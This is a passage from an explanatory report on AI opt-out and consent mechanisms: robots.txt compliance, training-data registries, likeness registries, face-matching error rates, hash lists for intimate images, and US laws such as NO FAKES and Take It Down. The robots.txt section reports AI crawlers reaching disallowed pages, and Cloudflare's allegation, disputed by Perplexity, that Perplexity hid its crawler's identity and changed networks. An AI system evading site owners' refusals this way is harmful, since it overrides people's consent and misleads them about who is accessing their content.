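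The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, which sells publishers a system for charging bots and so has an interest in showing that free signals fail. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from an earlier 3.3%. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported that the share had reached 30% by the fourth quarter, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages while someone is using ChatGPT.

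A 30% share sounds as if AI bots ignore three rules in ten, but it means something else. A bot that obeys a rule never requests the page, so its obedience is missing from the count of requests. Let *d* be the share of the pages bots want that owners have disallowed, and *i* the share of those pages that bots take anyway. Then the share of requests that break a rule is

b = d × i / (1 − d + d × i)

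A *b* of 30% would mean that bots ignored all of the rules if owners had disallowed 30% of the wanted pages, 43% of the rules if owners had disallowed half of the pages, and 18% if they had disallowed 70%. TollBit's figure is compatible with all three cases.

The formula also affects the trend, because *b* rises when more owners write rules, even if no bot changes its behaviour. This probably explains some of the rise from 3.3% to 30%, since owners were adding restrictions throughout the period. Still, none of these readings suggests that AI bots generally follow the rules.

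Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports much higher compliance, with bots following robots.txt 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites that use the company's tracking tools. But that figure covers all bots, and only 28% of the bot traffic is related to AI. If it is a share of visits and AI bots committed every violation, they would have broken the rules on about 5% of their visits (1.5 ÷ 28). That is still far below TollBit's 30%, so the two companies' customers must differ too. TollBit works for publishers, who have more reason to write rules and whose pages AI companies particularly want.

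### When the bot is running an errand

AI companies disagree partly about whether robots.txt covers page visits prompted by a user's question. OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because it visits pages in response to such questions. In December 2025, the company removed its earlier language about complying. Google and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, take the same position on their own fetchers. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026).

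TollBit counts any request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page fetchers it identified on European sites reached such pages. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the sites whose rules named them. A fetcher that few site owners have heard of will have few recorded bypasses, because few sites have a rule against it. Anthropic's fetcher is disallowed by 9% of European sites, compared with 26% in North America.

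The companies reasonably argue that fetching one page for one reader resembles opening it in a browser. But this is still an exemption from the opt-out, like the one that lets businesses call existing customers on a do-not-call list, and the companies that benefit from it wrote it.

In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was hiding its identity to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler, using undeclared names and changing networks. Perplexity disputed this. If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity was behaving like a caller who rotates through rented numbers.

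Companies that control access to websites have started to block crawlers, which the file alone cannot do. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and user-driven agents from pages with advertising on websites new to its network. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, and crawlers that disguise themselves risk losing trusted status on all of them.

Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The violinist may also depend on people finding her website, so she might hesitate to use robots.txt, the one signal she controls.

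### Registries and forms for training data

People whose pictures are on other people's websites need an opt-out that applies wherever the pictures appear. In 2022 Spawning, a company founded by artists and technologists, built a do-not-train registry. People could search LAION-5B, a public collection of links to 5.85 billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators, and mark their own work. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generator, said it would not train the next version on marked images. By spring 2023 Spawning had counted about 80 million marked works.

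Few registries have grown as fast as this one, but the opted-out works would make up about 1.4% of LAION-5B even if all of them were in it. California's DROP has reached 1.8% of the state's adults. Here too, the result depends on people who do nothing, and most people have never checked whether they appear in a training collection.

Other opt-outs each apply to a single company. In 2023 OpenAI offered artists a form for keeping images out of future training, and asked them to submit a copy of each image. In May 2024 it promised a tool called Media Manager that would let creators state their wishes about all their work. It aimed to have the tool ready by 2025 but missed that date. ChatGPT users can also switch off training on their own conversations, which is quick but doesn't help people whom other users write about.

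The forms take a lot of time for anyone with much to protect. If the violinist has 400 photographs online and spends two minutes submitting each one to each of ten developers, the work would take about 133 hours. A shared registry would cut this to one set of entries, as DROP did for data brokers.

In 2025 Meta told adult users in the European Union that it would start training AI on their public posts on 27 May unless they filled in an objection form. It also warned that it might still process information about people who object if somebody else posts their picture or mentions them, so the effect of an objection can depend on what others post.

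European copyright law gives such refusals more force than any other. Under a 2019 directive, developers may copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. For works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and those who signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025 promised to follow robots.txt.

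The law doesn't settle where owners should record an opt-out, and competing formats have multiplied. *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Venable, lists several, including TDMRep, Spawning's ai.txt and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The European Commission sought a study on the feasibility of a central opt-out registry, which could give developers one place to look.

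Even a perfect registry of this kind would not do what the violinist wants, because it would record the wishes of copyright owners, and the copyright in a concert photograph normally belongs to the photographer. If he agrees to let a developer use the picture, she cannot object through the copyright system.

### Why a later opt-out comes too late

A data broker can delete a row from its database. A trained model has no such row. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time:

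wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × g(wₜ, xₜ)

Here wₜ is the list of weights at step *t*, xₜ is the batch of training material for that step, *g* is the direction of change the software calculates from wₜ and xₜ, and η sets the size of the change.

Suppose the violinist's video was in batch 1,000 of a million. Even if the developer had saved the adjustment from that batch, subtracting it now would not produce the model that would have existed without her video, because *g* depends on the current weights as well as on the batch. Once batch 1,000 had changed the weights, every later batch produced a slightly different adjustment than it would have otherwise. To get a model without her video's influence, the developer would have to return to the weights from before batch 1,000 and redo all the later batches, which takes nearly as much computation as training the model again.

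Deleting the video from the developer's stored files therefore does not change the model. Developers can try "unlearning", further training that suppresses particular knowledge, but it is hard to prove that the knowledge is gone and not just harder to bring out. They can also filter the model's answers without changing its weights.

An opt-out from training has no effect until the developer trains a new model, and then only if it trains from scratch on data with the person's material removed. If the developer builds on the old weights, the new model can retain what the old one learned from that material. Unlike joining a do-not-call list, opting out of training in 2026 is in practice a request about models that don't exist yet.

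### Statements about a person

Opt-outs are weakest for what chatbots say about people, partly because an answer can draw on two sources. A chatbot may repeat what it learned in training, which the person described can't have removed, or it may summarise a page it has just fetched. Site owners have some control over the second source, because a site that blocks OpenAI's search crawler can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a navigational link, according to PPC Land. The person described on the page has no equivalent way to opt out.

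In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person, but not the date alone. Blocking by name also blocks information about everyone else who shares the name.

Deleting information at its source may work better. If DROP makes a people-search site erase the violinist's file, a chatbot can no longer fetch it from that site. DROP covers data brokers but not newspapers, and it leaves public records in place, but it is the only remedy discussed here that removes the information instead of asking AI companies not to repeat it.

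### OpenAI's switch to prior consent for likenesses

Opponents of unwanted replicas won their clearest concession without a registry. After OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, in autumn 2025, users quickly posted many fake videos of real people on social media, including a set that showed Martin Luther King stealing from a grocery store. Robin Williams's daughter publicly asked fans to stop sending her deepfakes of her father.

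The actor Bryan Cranston found unauthorised versions of himself and contacted SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. In October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement with Hollywood organisations promising stronger protection against imitations of people who haven't opted in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. OpenAI also blocked Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness. It kept a looser rule for historical figures, citing "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict them if their estates agree.

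One advantage of prior consent over an opt-out list is that a video generator doesn't have to identify strangers in uploaded photographs. To honour an opt-out, it has to work out who a face belongs to and whether that person has objected. Under prior consent, it can refuse every real person's face unless that person has recorded permission, so a violinist the developer has never heard of gets the same protection as a well-known actor. This works much less well for names typed into a prompt, where the tool can only refuse people it recognises.

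OpenAI had few ways to resist because it is a large company with a public address, it wanted Hollywood's business, and its critics were famous and had a union. None of that applies to somebody running a face-swapping program at home. OpenAI did change the default, but nobody has published counts of unauthorised likenesses on Sora before and after the change, so its effect on the number of such videos is unknown.

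YouTube's likeness detection is an opt-out registry run by a gatekeeper, and it puts the work on the person depicted. At the time of the OpenAI statement, YouTube was extending it to all members of its Partner Program, which shares advertising money with creators. A creator submits a government ID and a short video selfie, and YouTube looks for AI-generated videos that show that face. The creator decides whether to ask for removal, and YouTube reviews the request under its privacy guidelines. The system didn't cover voices, and it acts only after someone has uploaded the video. The violinist would have to qualify for the Partner Program and give YouTube a recording of her face before she could use it.

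Voice-cloning companies had weaker controls. Consumer Reports tested six products in 2025 and found that four relied on little more than a box in which users declared that they had the right to clone the voice, which does not show that the speaker consented.

### The Human Consent Registry

Each of the controls above applies only to the company that offers it. RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, Nikki Hexum, Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther, has built a registry meant to work across all of these companies. The nonprofit launched in May 2026 and opened the Human Consent Registry on 23 June at the European Parliament in Brussels. It has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation.

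The registry extends Really Simple Licensing, a format from late 2025 in which website owners state the terms on which AI companies may use their pages. The new standard attaches those terms to a person instead of a web address, so they apply wherever her face or voice appears. The violinist cannot set such terms with robots.txt.

Signing up is free and open to people in the United States and the European Union, according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*. The form asks for a name, a profession and something that helps to identify the person, such as a website or a social media account. The applicant also has to verify her identity. An agent, union or manager can handle the entry for someone who has one. The person then picks one of three levels, coloured like a traffic light:

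| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Allowed (green) | AI systems may use the identity |
| Allowed with terms (yellow) | They may use it on conditions, such as permission, credit, payment or limits |
| Prohibited (red) | They may not use it |

A person who registers receives a Human Consent ID, which is attached to a machine-readable version of their choice. In its press release for the registry's opening, *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), RSL Media promised that AI systems "will be able to check" the registry before using protected rights. The registry's "identity" category covers name, image, likeness, voice and movement. RSL Media plans to add creative works, fictional characters and trademarks as separate categories.

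As Gizmodo describes the form, one choice covers a person's whole identity, which doesn't suit the three uses well. Read literally, a violinist's choice of red to stop fake advertisements also bars a chatbot from mentioning her name when someone asks who played a concert. She might prefer yellow, but then a developer has to read her conditions. A program can handle "no" far more easily than a list of exceptions.

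The Human Consent Foundation's home page, *Protect Human Creativity*, lists no AI developers among its supporters, who are the talent agency CAA, the Music Artists Coalition and ten actors, directors and producers. The closest the AI industry came to an endorsement was at the launch, when the co-chief executive of Flawless, a company that makes AI tools for film, praised the registry but didn't promise to consult it.

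The foundation's home page gives no count of registrations either. To test whether the registry has any effect, researchers could recruit 200 volunteers, register a random half, wait three months, and then ask the main image and voice tools to imitate all 200. Until some developer starts checking the registry, the tools would probably imitate both halves equally often.

### Does the signal have to come first?

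The founders argue that developers can't be expected to honour wishes they can't look up. As Hexum puts it, "AI can't respect rights it can't see." Consent records now sit in contracts, private databases and agents' files, so a developer who wanted to comply would have to ask about each person separately. RSL Media's *Protect your rights* adds that governments are writing consent laws without the technology to enforce them. On this view, a shared list has to exist before developers can be required to check it.

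An existing opt-out list saves lawmakers time, but they don't have to wait for one. California passed its Delete Act in 2023 and opened its deletion-request platform, DROP, in 2026, which shows that a legislature can create the duty first and have the list built to fit it. Robots.txt, by contrast, existed for 25 years before European copyright law gave machine-readable refusals legal weight, so developers already had a working signal to follow.

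The robots.txt record also shows that, before they have a legal duty to comply, operators follow a voluntary signal while it burdens them little and reinterpret it when it becomes burdensome, as several did for page fetchers. A developer that checked the Human Consent Registry would have to refuse some paying customers, who could take the same request to a competitor that doesn't check.

Critics therefore expect the registry to affect only companies that choose to comply. Venable points out that it has no force of law and gives nobody a new right to sue, and that companies acting in bad faith can ignore it. The share of companies that comply can also overstate the registry's effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tools that check the registry produce 90% of all AI images but only 10% of unwanted replicas, because the people who make those replicas already avoid strict tools. Even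 if everyone registered, the registry would prevent only one unwanted replica in ten.

Venable objects that a studio or record label could make broad AI permission a condition of employment, turning the yellow level, "allowed with terms", into a standard clause that performers can't refuse. The registry would then record permissions that people gave because they needed the work. Companies similarly learned to collect telephone consent in bulk through small print.

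An entry may still be useful to the person who made it, even if no AI company reads the registry, because it is dated evidence of a refusal. According to *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* (Newman, 2026), the registry's timestamped records could help regulators investigating violations and people challenging unauthorised uses. If a company had been told about the violinist's red entry, it would find it harder to argue in court that it thought she wouldn't mind. This would help her only if she has a claim under some other law and can find the company that made the replica.

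## Recognising a registered person by name, face or voice

An AI service can't honour the violinist's refusal unless it detects that a request is about her. It can't match her name or face as exactly as a phone number, because other people share her name and no two photographs of her are identical. Software can only estimate how similar two faces or voices are, and somebody has to decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

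A service could check at three points:

1. The written request. Checking text costs almost nothing and can stop a job before it starts, but the user may not have typed a name.
2. An uploaded photo or recording. Anyone who wants a convincing fake of a little-known person usually has to supply one, because the model hasn't learned what that person looks or sounds like.
3. The finished output. This catches fakes of famous people whose faces the model already knows, but the service has to check everything it makes.

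### Names

If 10 million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States registered, or one in 34, and they were spread evenly across the population, any name that 24 or more people share would probably belong to at least one registered person. A service that refused every registered name would therefore refuse most ordinary ones. For example, a woman called Maria Garcia couldn't order a picture for her birthday card because another Maria Garcia had registered.

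Refusing requests by name also misses many that involve registered people, because users misspell names, use nicknames or write a description such as "the violinist who played at the mayor's wedding". The Human Consent Registry records details such as profession, which can distinguish two people with the same name, but only if the user mentions them. Names are more useful for deciding which faces to compare.

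### Similarity scores and thresholds

Face recognition software turns a face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it, and compares two templates to get a similarity score. The system's owner sets a threshold and treats any two faces that score above it as the same person. The false match rate is the chance that two different people score above the threshold. With a lower threshold, the system finds more genuine matches but also more false ones.

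*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a specialist at the US standards agency NIST, illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One 2014 algorithm would match them only at a threshold so low that 48% of pairs of different people would also match. A 2024 algorithm matches them at a threshold that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people reach.

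NIST also tests how well developers' software can find one person in a gallery of 12 million. NIST sets the match threshold so that three searches in 1,000 produce a false match, then measures how often the software misses someone who is in the gallery (Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*). In early 2023 Idemia had the best result on mugshots, correctly matching 99.88% (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it again came first in the 12-million test, and that its errors in the visa and border test fell by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

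Grother also put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for himself with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, from photographs that included a full profile and one taken 17 years after the portrait. They failed on a few others. He didn't appear in the top 50 when he searched with one photograph, and only one algorithm found him from another, in 15th place.

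### Ten million faces

Even a very low false match rate causes trouble when the registry is large. If the registry holds N faces and p is the false match rate for one comparison, then

average number of wrong matches per image = N × p

With 10 million registered faces and a false match rate of one in a million, each face checked produces about ten wrong matches, so the service would flag nearly every image with a face in it. At one in a billion, it would wrongly flag about one image in 100. If it makes 100 million images a day, each with one face, it would wrongly flag about a million of them. If another 50,000 of the day's images showed registered people and the software caught them all, fewer than one flag in 20 would be right.

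Good software can do somewhat better on good photographs. A rate of three false alarms per 1,000 searches of 12 million faces is about one per 4 billion comparisons, which would cut the wrong flags to 250,000 a day.

Mugshots are easy to match because the subject faces the camera in good light. Grother warns that misses and false matches both rise as the head turns, and that very small, blurry images of different people can get high similarity scores. Many AI-generated pictures show profiles, crowds or stylised faces.

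A developer would also struggle to prove that its error rate was low enough. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, apply the same arithmetic to software that recognises copies of pictures. They calculate that a registry of 10 million entries needs an error rate of one in a billion to keep wrong matches to 1% of queries. Their benchmark had almost 99,000 images on file, which was too few to measure a rate that low.

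Computing power is a smaller obstacle. ROC (2025), a face recognition company, reports that its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. At that speed, checking 100 million images a day against 10 million faces would take about 1,400 such machines running nonstop, which a company handling that many images could probably afford.

If the service refused every flagged image, it would turn away a million innocent requests a day. If human reviewers checked each one for ten seconds instead, the service would need about 350 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would be looking at customers' private pictures.

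A third option is to let the registered people review the flags. If 10 million people shared a million wrong flags a day, each would review one every ten days, which many would accept. YouTube's likeness detection, the closest thing to a working face registry, does this with videos that are already public. In May 2026 YouTube announced that it would open the tool to all creators over 18, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*, so the violinist no longer has to qualify for the Partner Program. YouTube warns creators that the tool may also show them genuine footage of themselves. An image generator couldn't do this, because a wrong flag would send a customer's private picture to a stranger who looks like the person in it.

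### Narrowing the search

A service can cut the errors by checking fewer images or comparing each image with fewer faces. Suppose that 5 million of the 100 million daily requests include a photograph of a face, that 2 million contain a person's name, and that 50 registered people share each name.

| What the service compares | Faces compared per image | Wrong flags a day at one in a million | Wrong flags a day at one in a billion |
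|---|---|---|---|
| Every finished image with the whole registry | 10 million | Nearly 100 million | 1 million |
| Uploaded photographs with the whole registry | 10 million | Nearly 5 million | 50,000 |
| Images requested by name with registered people of that name | 50 | 100 | One every ten days |

Searching by name makes even the weaker false match rate workable, but it doesn't protect a woman whose neighbour uploads her photograph without naming her. Many fake nudes of private individuals begin this way. To protect her, the service has to compare every uploaded face with the whole registry.

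The figures for searching by name are also too optimistic, because software confuses some people more than others. Grother reports one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35, at a fixed threshold with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. The rate was about one in 24,000 for pairs of men from Eastern Europe and one in 1,550 for pairs from West Africa, which is about 21 times the nominal rate. People who share a name often share ancestry too, so a search by name tends to compare people the software is likely to mix up. If the same 21-fold gap held at the stricter threshold, 100 wrong flags a day could become about 2,000 for the worst-affected groups.

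If a service lets people animate only their own faces, it just has to compare the uploaded photograph with a live selfie from the user and doesn't need to search a registry.

### Voices

Voice matching works the same way but is less accurate. On VoxCeleb, a standard public test set of celebrity interview clips, good systems have an error rate of around 1% or slightly less when the threshold is set so that false matches and misses are equally common. At a false match rate of 1%, a system would wrongly match each clip with about 100,000 of 10 million registered voices. The owner could raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the system would then miss more clips that imitate a registered person.

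There is also less evidence on how voice matching performs at scale. NIST has search benchmarks for faces, irises, fingerprints and tattoos, but Grother lists its voice benchmark as a one-to-one test, which checks only whether two recordings come from the same speaker. YouTube's tool doesn't match voices yet, though the company hoped to add voice matching in 2026. One-to-one comparison is again the practical choice for voice cloning. The service asks the user to read a sentence aloud and checks that the voice matches the uploaded sample.

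### Twins, lookalikes and caricatures

Some mistakes remain even with a better threshold. According to Grother, about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, so a registry of 10 million would include about 70,000 twins. If only one twin registers, a service that obeys the registry will probably refuse the unregistered twin's own holiday pictures. Other siblings can cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

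Image generators also invent faces, and with 10 million people on file, an invented face will sometimes resemble a registered one. The user hasn't tried to imitate anybody and the registered person may never see the picture, so it is hard to say who has been wronged. The software would still flag the picture, as it would a deliberate fake.

Caricatures cause the opposite error. People can recognise a politician in a cartoon with an enormous chin, but software that measures facial proportions may not. The registry also has to decide whether it covers caricature at all, because a similarity score doesn't show whether a picture is a joke or a fraud. YouTube's reviewers make that judgement and may keep a video up because it is parody or satire, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).

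### Lists of known abusive images

StopNCII is an opt-out list that already works on pictures at scale without recognising anybody. It is for adults whose intimate images somebody has shared, or might share, without their consent. The person selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which calculates a hash and sends only that. Participating platforms compare it with the hashes of pictures that users upload.

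An ordinary hash does not work for this, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. These lists therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images taken before the person was 18, uses PDQ, a 256-bit perceptual hash that Facebook released.

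StopNCII was protecting 2 million images in November 2025, 97% more than a year earlier, and had handled more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Take It Down received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023.

Those figures measure use of the lists, as registrations do for a do-not-call list, and don't show how many uploads platforms blocked. SWGfL, the British charity behind StopNCII, also runs a helpline that has reported 450,000 images for removal since 2015, according to its *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. Websites have removed 90% of them. That is a good result, but those images were already online, so it doesn't show how well the hash list blocks uploads.

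Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) concluded that the evidence suggests hash matching is effective. The regulator told platforms to have it, or something equally effective, in place by 30 September 2026.

The technique detects copies much more reliably after some changes to a picture than after others. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, which used product photographs, PDQ found nearly every copy that had been compressed or resized. It found none that had been cropped to 70% of the original width and height or rotated by 15 degrees, so someone can evade the list by cropping the picture. Across all the alterations, PDQ detected about half of the copies at a false match rate of one in 10 million, and the best method detected about three quarters.

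The benchmark also tested PDQ on 1,000 other photographs of products that already had pictures on file, and it matched almost none of them. A list of known pictures needs this, because otherwise it would block innocent photographs of the same person. But it also means the list can't protect a woman from new fakes. If somebody uses an AI tool to make 50 fake nudes of her, she needs a copy of each one to register it.

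Many victims don't have copies of the images. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a campaigner says that women who were drugged and raped, and whose attacker may have filmed it, are searching the internet for pictures of themselves.

Someone also has to decide which pictures belong on a picture list. All sexual images of children belong on one, because they are illegal whatever the child or parent says. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) points out that a sexual image of an adult doesn't show whether the person consented, so a reliable database is harder to build.

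The registry has to rely on what the person registering an image says about it, and that person could be lying. A man could register a news photograph to get it taken down, and the platform would receive only a hash of it. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) therefore says that platforms should probably have people check more of the matches when the hashes are unverified.

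### Proving who is signing up

False registration is a bigger threat to an identity registry than to a do-not-call list. Somebody could register a politician's face as "prohibited" to suppress satire. Worse, a fraudster could register the violinist's face under his own name and mark it "allowed", and services would then appear to have her permission.

Registering a face takes much stronger proof than clicking a link in an e-mail. YouTube can take up to five days to check a creator's government ID and selfie video. It compares the selfie with only the ID photograph, so false matches are rare. But the requirement puts people off, and some creators have objected to handing over their ID, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*. It may especially deter people who care most about their privacy.

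A determined fraudster can still get through. Grother notes that faces are easy to copy from social media, company websites and wedding photographs, and that an attacker can feed the system a fake video in place of the camera's. Fraudsters can also use morphing, which blends photographs of two people into one that resembles both. If a registry accepted photographs by e-mail, one morphed portrait could register two people. A live video, which the registry can compare with the submitted photograph, makes this harder.

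### Children and the dead

Children need protection from fake images as much as adults do. Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed somebody had faked or altered sexual images of them, up from 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

Face registries suit children badly. YouTube's tool accepts only adults, and many children have no photo ID, so a parent would have to register them and prove the relationship. Grother lists children among the remaining sources of error in face recognition, along with long gaps between photographs. Apple warns that its Face ID phone lock is more likely to make mistakes with children under 13 because their features may not have fully developed. A template made at age six would need replacing every few years, and the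 registry would have to pass control to the child at 18.

Because a dead person can't record a selfie, relatives would have to supply photographs and proof that they speak for the estate. Two children of the same actor may disagree about whether a studio can use his face. The registry would also need a rule for when the entry ends. A US do-not-call entry ends when the phone company reassigns the number, which has no equivalent for a face.

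### What a leak would expose

A person can change a leaked phone number, but not her face or voice. A thief who stole a registry's face and voice templates, along with software that could read them, could search for the same people in any photograph or recording he had. If the registry also stored names and ID documents, he could put a name to each face. This would do little harm to the violinist, whose concerts are online, but it could do great harm to someone hiding from a violent former partner, who has a strong reason to join the registry.

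Storing codes instead of pictures still leaves a risk that someone could rebuild the pictures. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator to rebuild photographs from four kinds of perceptual hash, including PDQ. They used only 1,000 celebrity portraits and a graphics card from 2015, and the training took about 86 hours. The rebuilt pictures weren't exact, but many showed the person's hair, face shape and other features. Take It Down had told users that nobody could recreate their images from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues recommend treating the hashes almost as carefully as the pictures.

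Face templates may be even more revealing, because they are designed to record what distinguishes one person from another. A registry can't scramble them with an ordinary hash either, because two photographs of the same person give slightly different templates, whose hashes wouldn't match.

If the registry gave its templates to every AI service, each service would hold face templates for 10 million people, and a leak from any one would expose them all. If the registry instead kept the templates and had services send in pictures for checking, a single large service would send it 100 million images a day, many of them private. Cryptographic methods can compare templates without revealing them, much as private matching does for phone numbers, but they need far more computing, which would be a serious obstacle at this scale.

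Any of these systems would also process the faces of people who never signed up. YouTube scans every face in newly uploaded videos, including children's, to find enrolled creators. It says it immediately discards the data on everyone else and can't use it to identify them. It keeps an enrolled creator's face template for up to three years after their last sign-in, and deletes it if they leave.

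## Who could be made to check an identity registry, and who would escape

An identity registry works only if some company checks it while it can still refuse. People who make malicious fakes won't check, so the duty would have to fall on the companies they rely on, as it does on phone companies for illegal calls. A fake of the violinist may involve a company that runs an AI model, a store that offers the app, a site that hosts the result, an advertising company and a payment company.

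### What each gatekeeper can see

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider that runs the model on its own computers | The typed request, any uploaded photo or recording, and the result | Where the result goes and why the user wants it |
| App store | The app's description and its developer's account | What users ask the app to make |
| Site that offers AI models for download | The files and their descriptions | What people make after downloading them |
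| Social platform or web host | The finished picture, video or recording, and the account that posted it | Which tool made it and whether the person agreed |
| Advertising company | The advertisement, who pays for it and where it leads | Whether the advertiser had permission, unless it asks |
| Payment company | The seller's name and the amounts | The pictures and voices |

Only the AI provider can stop a fake before it exists. Social platforms and advertising companies act later, but they see fakes from every tool, including models that people run at home. App stores and payment companies never see the face, so they can't compare it with a registry. They could still refuse to deal with services that don't check, much as phone companies must refuse calls from any company missing from the FCC's database.

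### The NO FAKES Act

The main American proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026. It was the fourth version in roughly three years, according to *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm CMS. Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so its rules are still proposals.

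The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. Anyone who distributed a replica to the public without permission could be liable, but someone who made one and kept it would not be. Permission would have to be written, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses. A living adult could grant it for at most ten years at a time.

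Anyone who posted a replica would be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the person replicated hadn't agreed. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company that isn't an online service at least $25,000. If the victim's losses and the profits from the fake added up to more than that, the violator would owe the larger amount instead.

Platforms would get a more lenient rule. A video site would become liable only after it received a notice or court order about a particular replica, or deliberately avoided receiving one. The notice would have to identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The site would then have to remove the material as soon as feasible, take a digital fingerprint of it, and remove matching copies that people upload later.

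Suppose 30 copies of a fake advertisement are already on the site when the violinist complains, and she identifies only one in her notice. The site must remove that copy and any matching copy uploaded afterwards, but the other 29 can stay until she identifies them too. The fingerprint must also be so specific that a false match is practically impossible. A new fake therefore needs a new notice, just as it needs a new hash on StopNCII.

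A site that broke the rules despite a good-faith effort to comply would owe at least $25,000 per work. One that made no such effort could owe $5,000 for every copy and showing, up to $750,000 per work. The bill would count as an intellectual-property law under Section 230, so platforms couldn't use that section's immunity against these claims.

The bill would cover AI tools only in narrow cases. A seller would be liable for a product that is designed mainly to imitate specifically identified people without permission, that has little other commercial use, or that the seller promotes for that purpose. An add-on file that makes an image generator good at drawing one actress would probably be covered. A general image generator would not, and the bill shields its developer from liability for replicas that users publish. So AI providers, who are best placed to prevent fakes, would have almost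 no new duties.

The bill would not create an opt-out registry. The Copyright Office would keep one public directory of the agents who receive notices for platforms and another of registered rights in dead people's likenesses. It would not keep a list of living people who have opted out. Platforms would have no general duty to look for replicas.

Venable suggests that, if the bill passes, an AI company's failure to check the Human Consent Registry could be evidence that it knowingly disregarded people's rights. The bill's wording gives some support for this against an advertiser, because deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge. It gives much less support against a video site, which must first receive a notice about particular material, because a registry entry names only a person.

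### The duty to remove intimate images

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person didn't consent, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick.

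The person doesn't need an account on the platform. She also doesn't have to report every duplicate, because the platform must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses. Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is uncertain. The FTC suggests that platforms hash images they have removed and share the hashes with StopNCII, but doesn't require it. The NO FAKES Act would leave her to find the copies already online.

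A violation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act can cost a platform $53,088. On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. The agency told each site that it appeared to have no way for people to request removal, and gave it 48 hours to get in touch (FTC, 2026). If a platform ignores a request, the person can report it to the FTC (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The law does not cover internet access or e-mail providers, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

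The removal duty applies only after a picture has been posted and reported. The platform doesn't have to recognise the woman in it, which avoids false matches between faces. But the duty can't help her until she knows that the picture exists and where it is.

### State laws, Denmark and Britain

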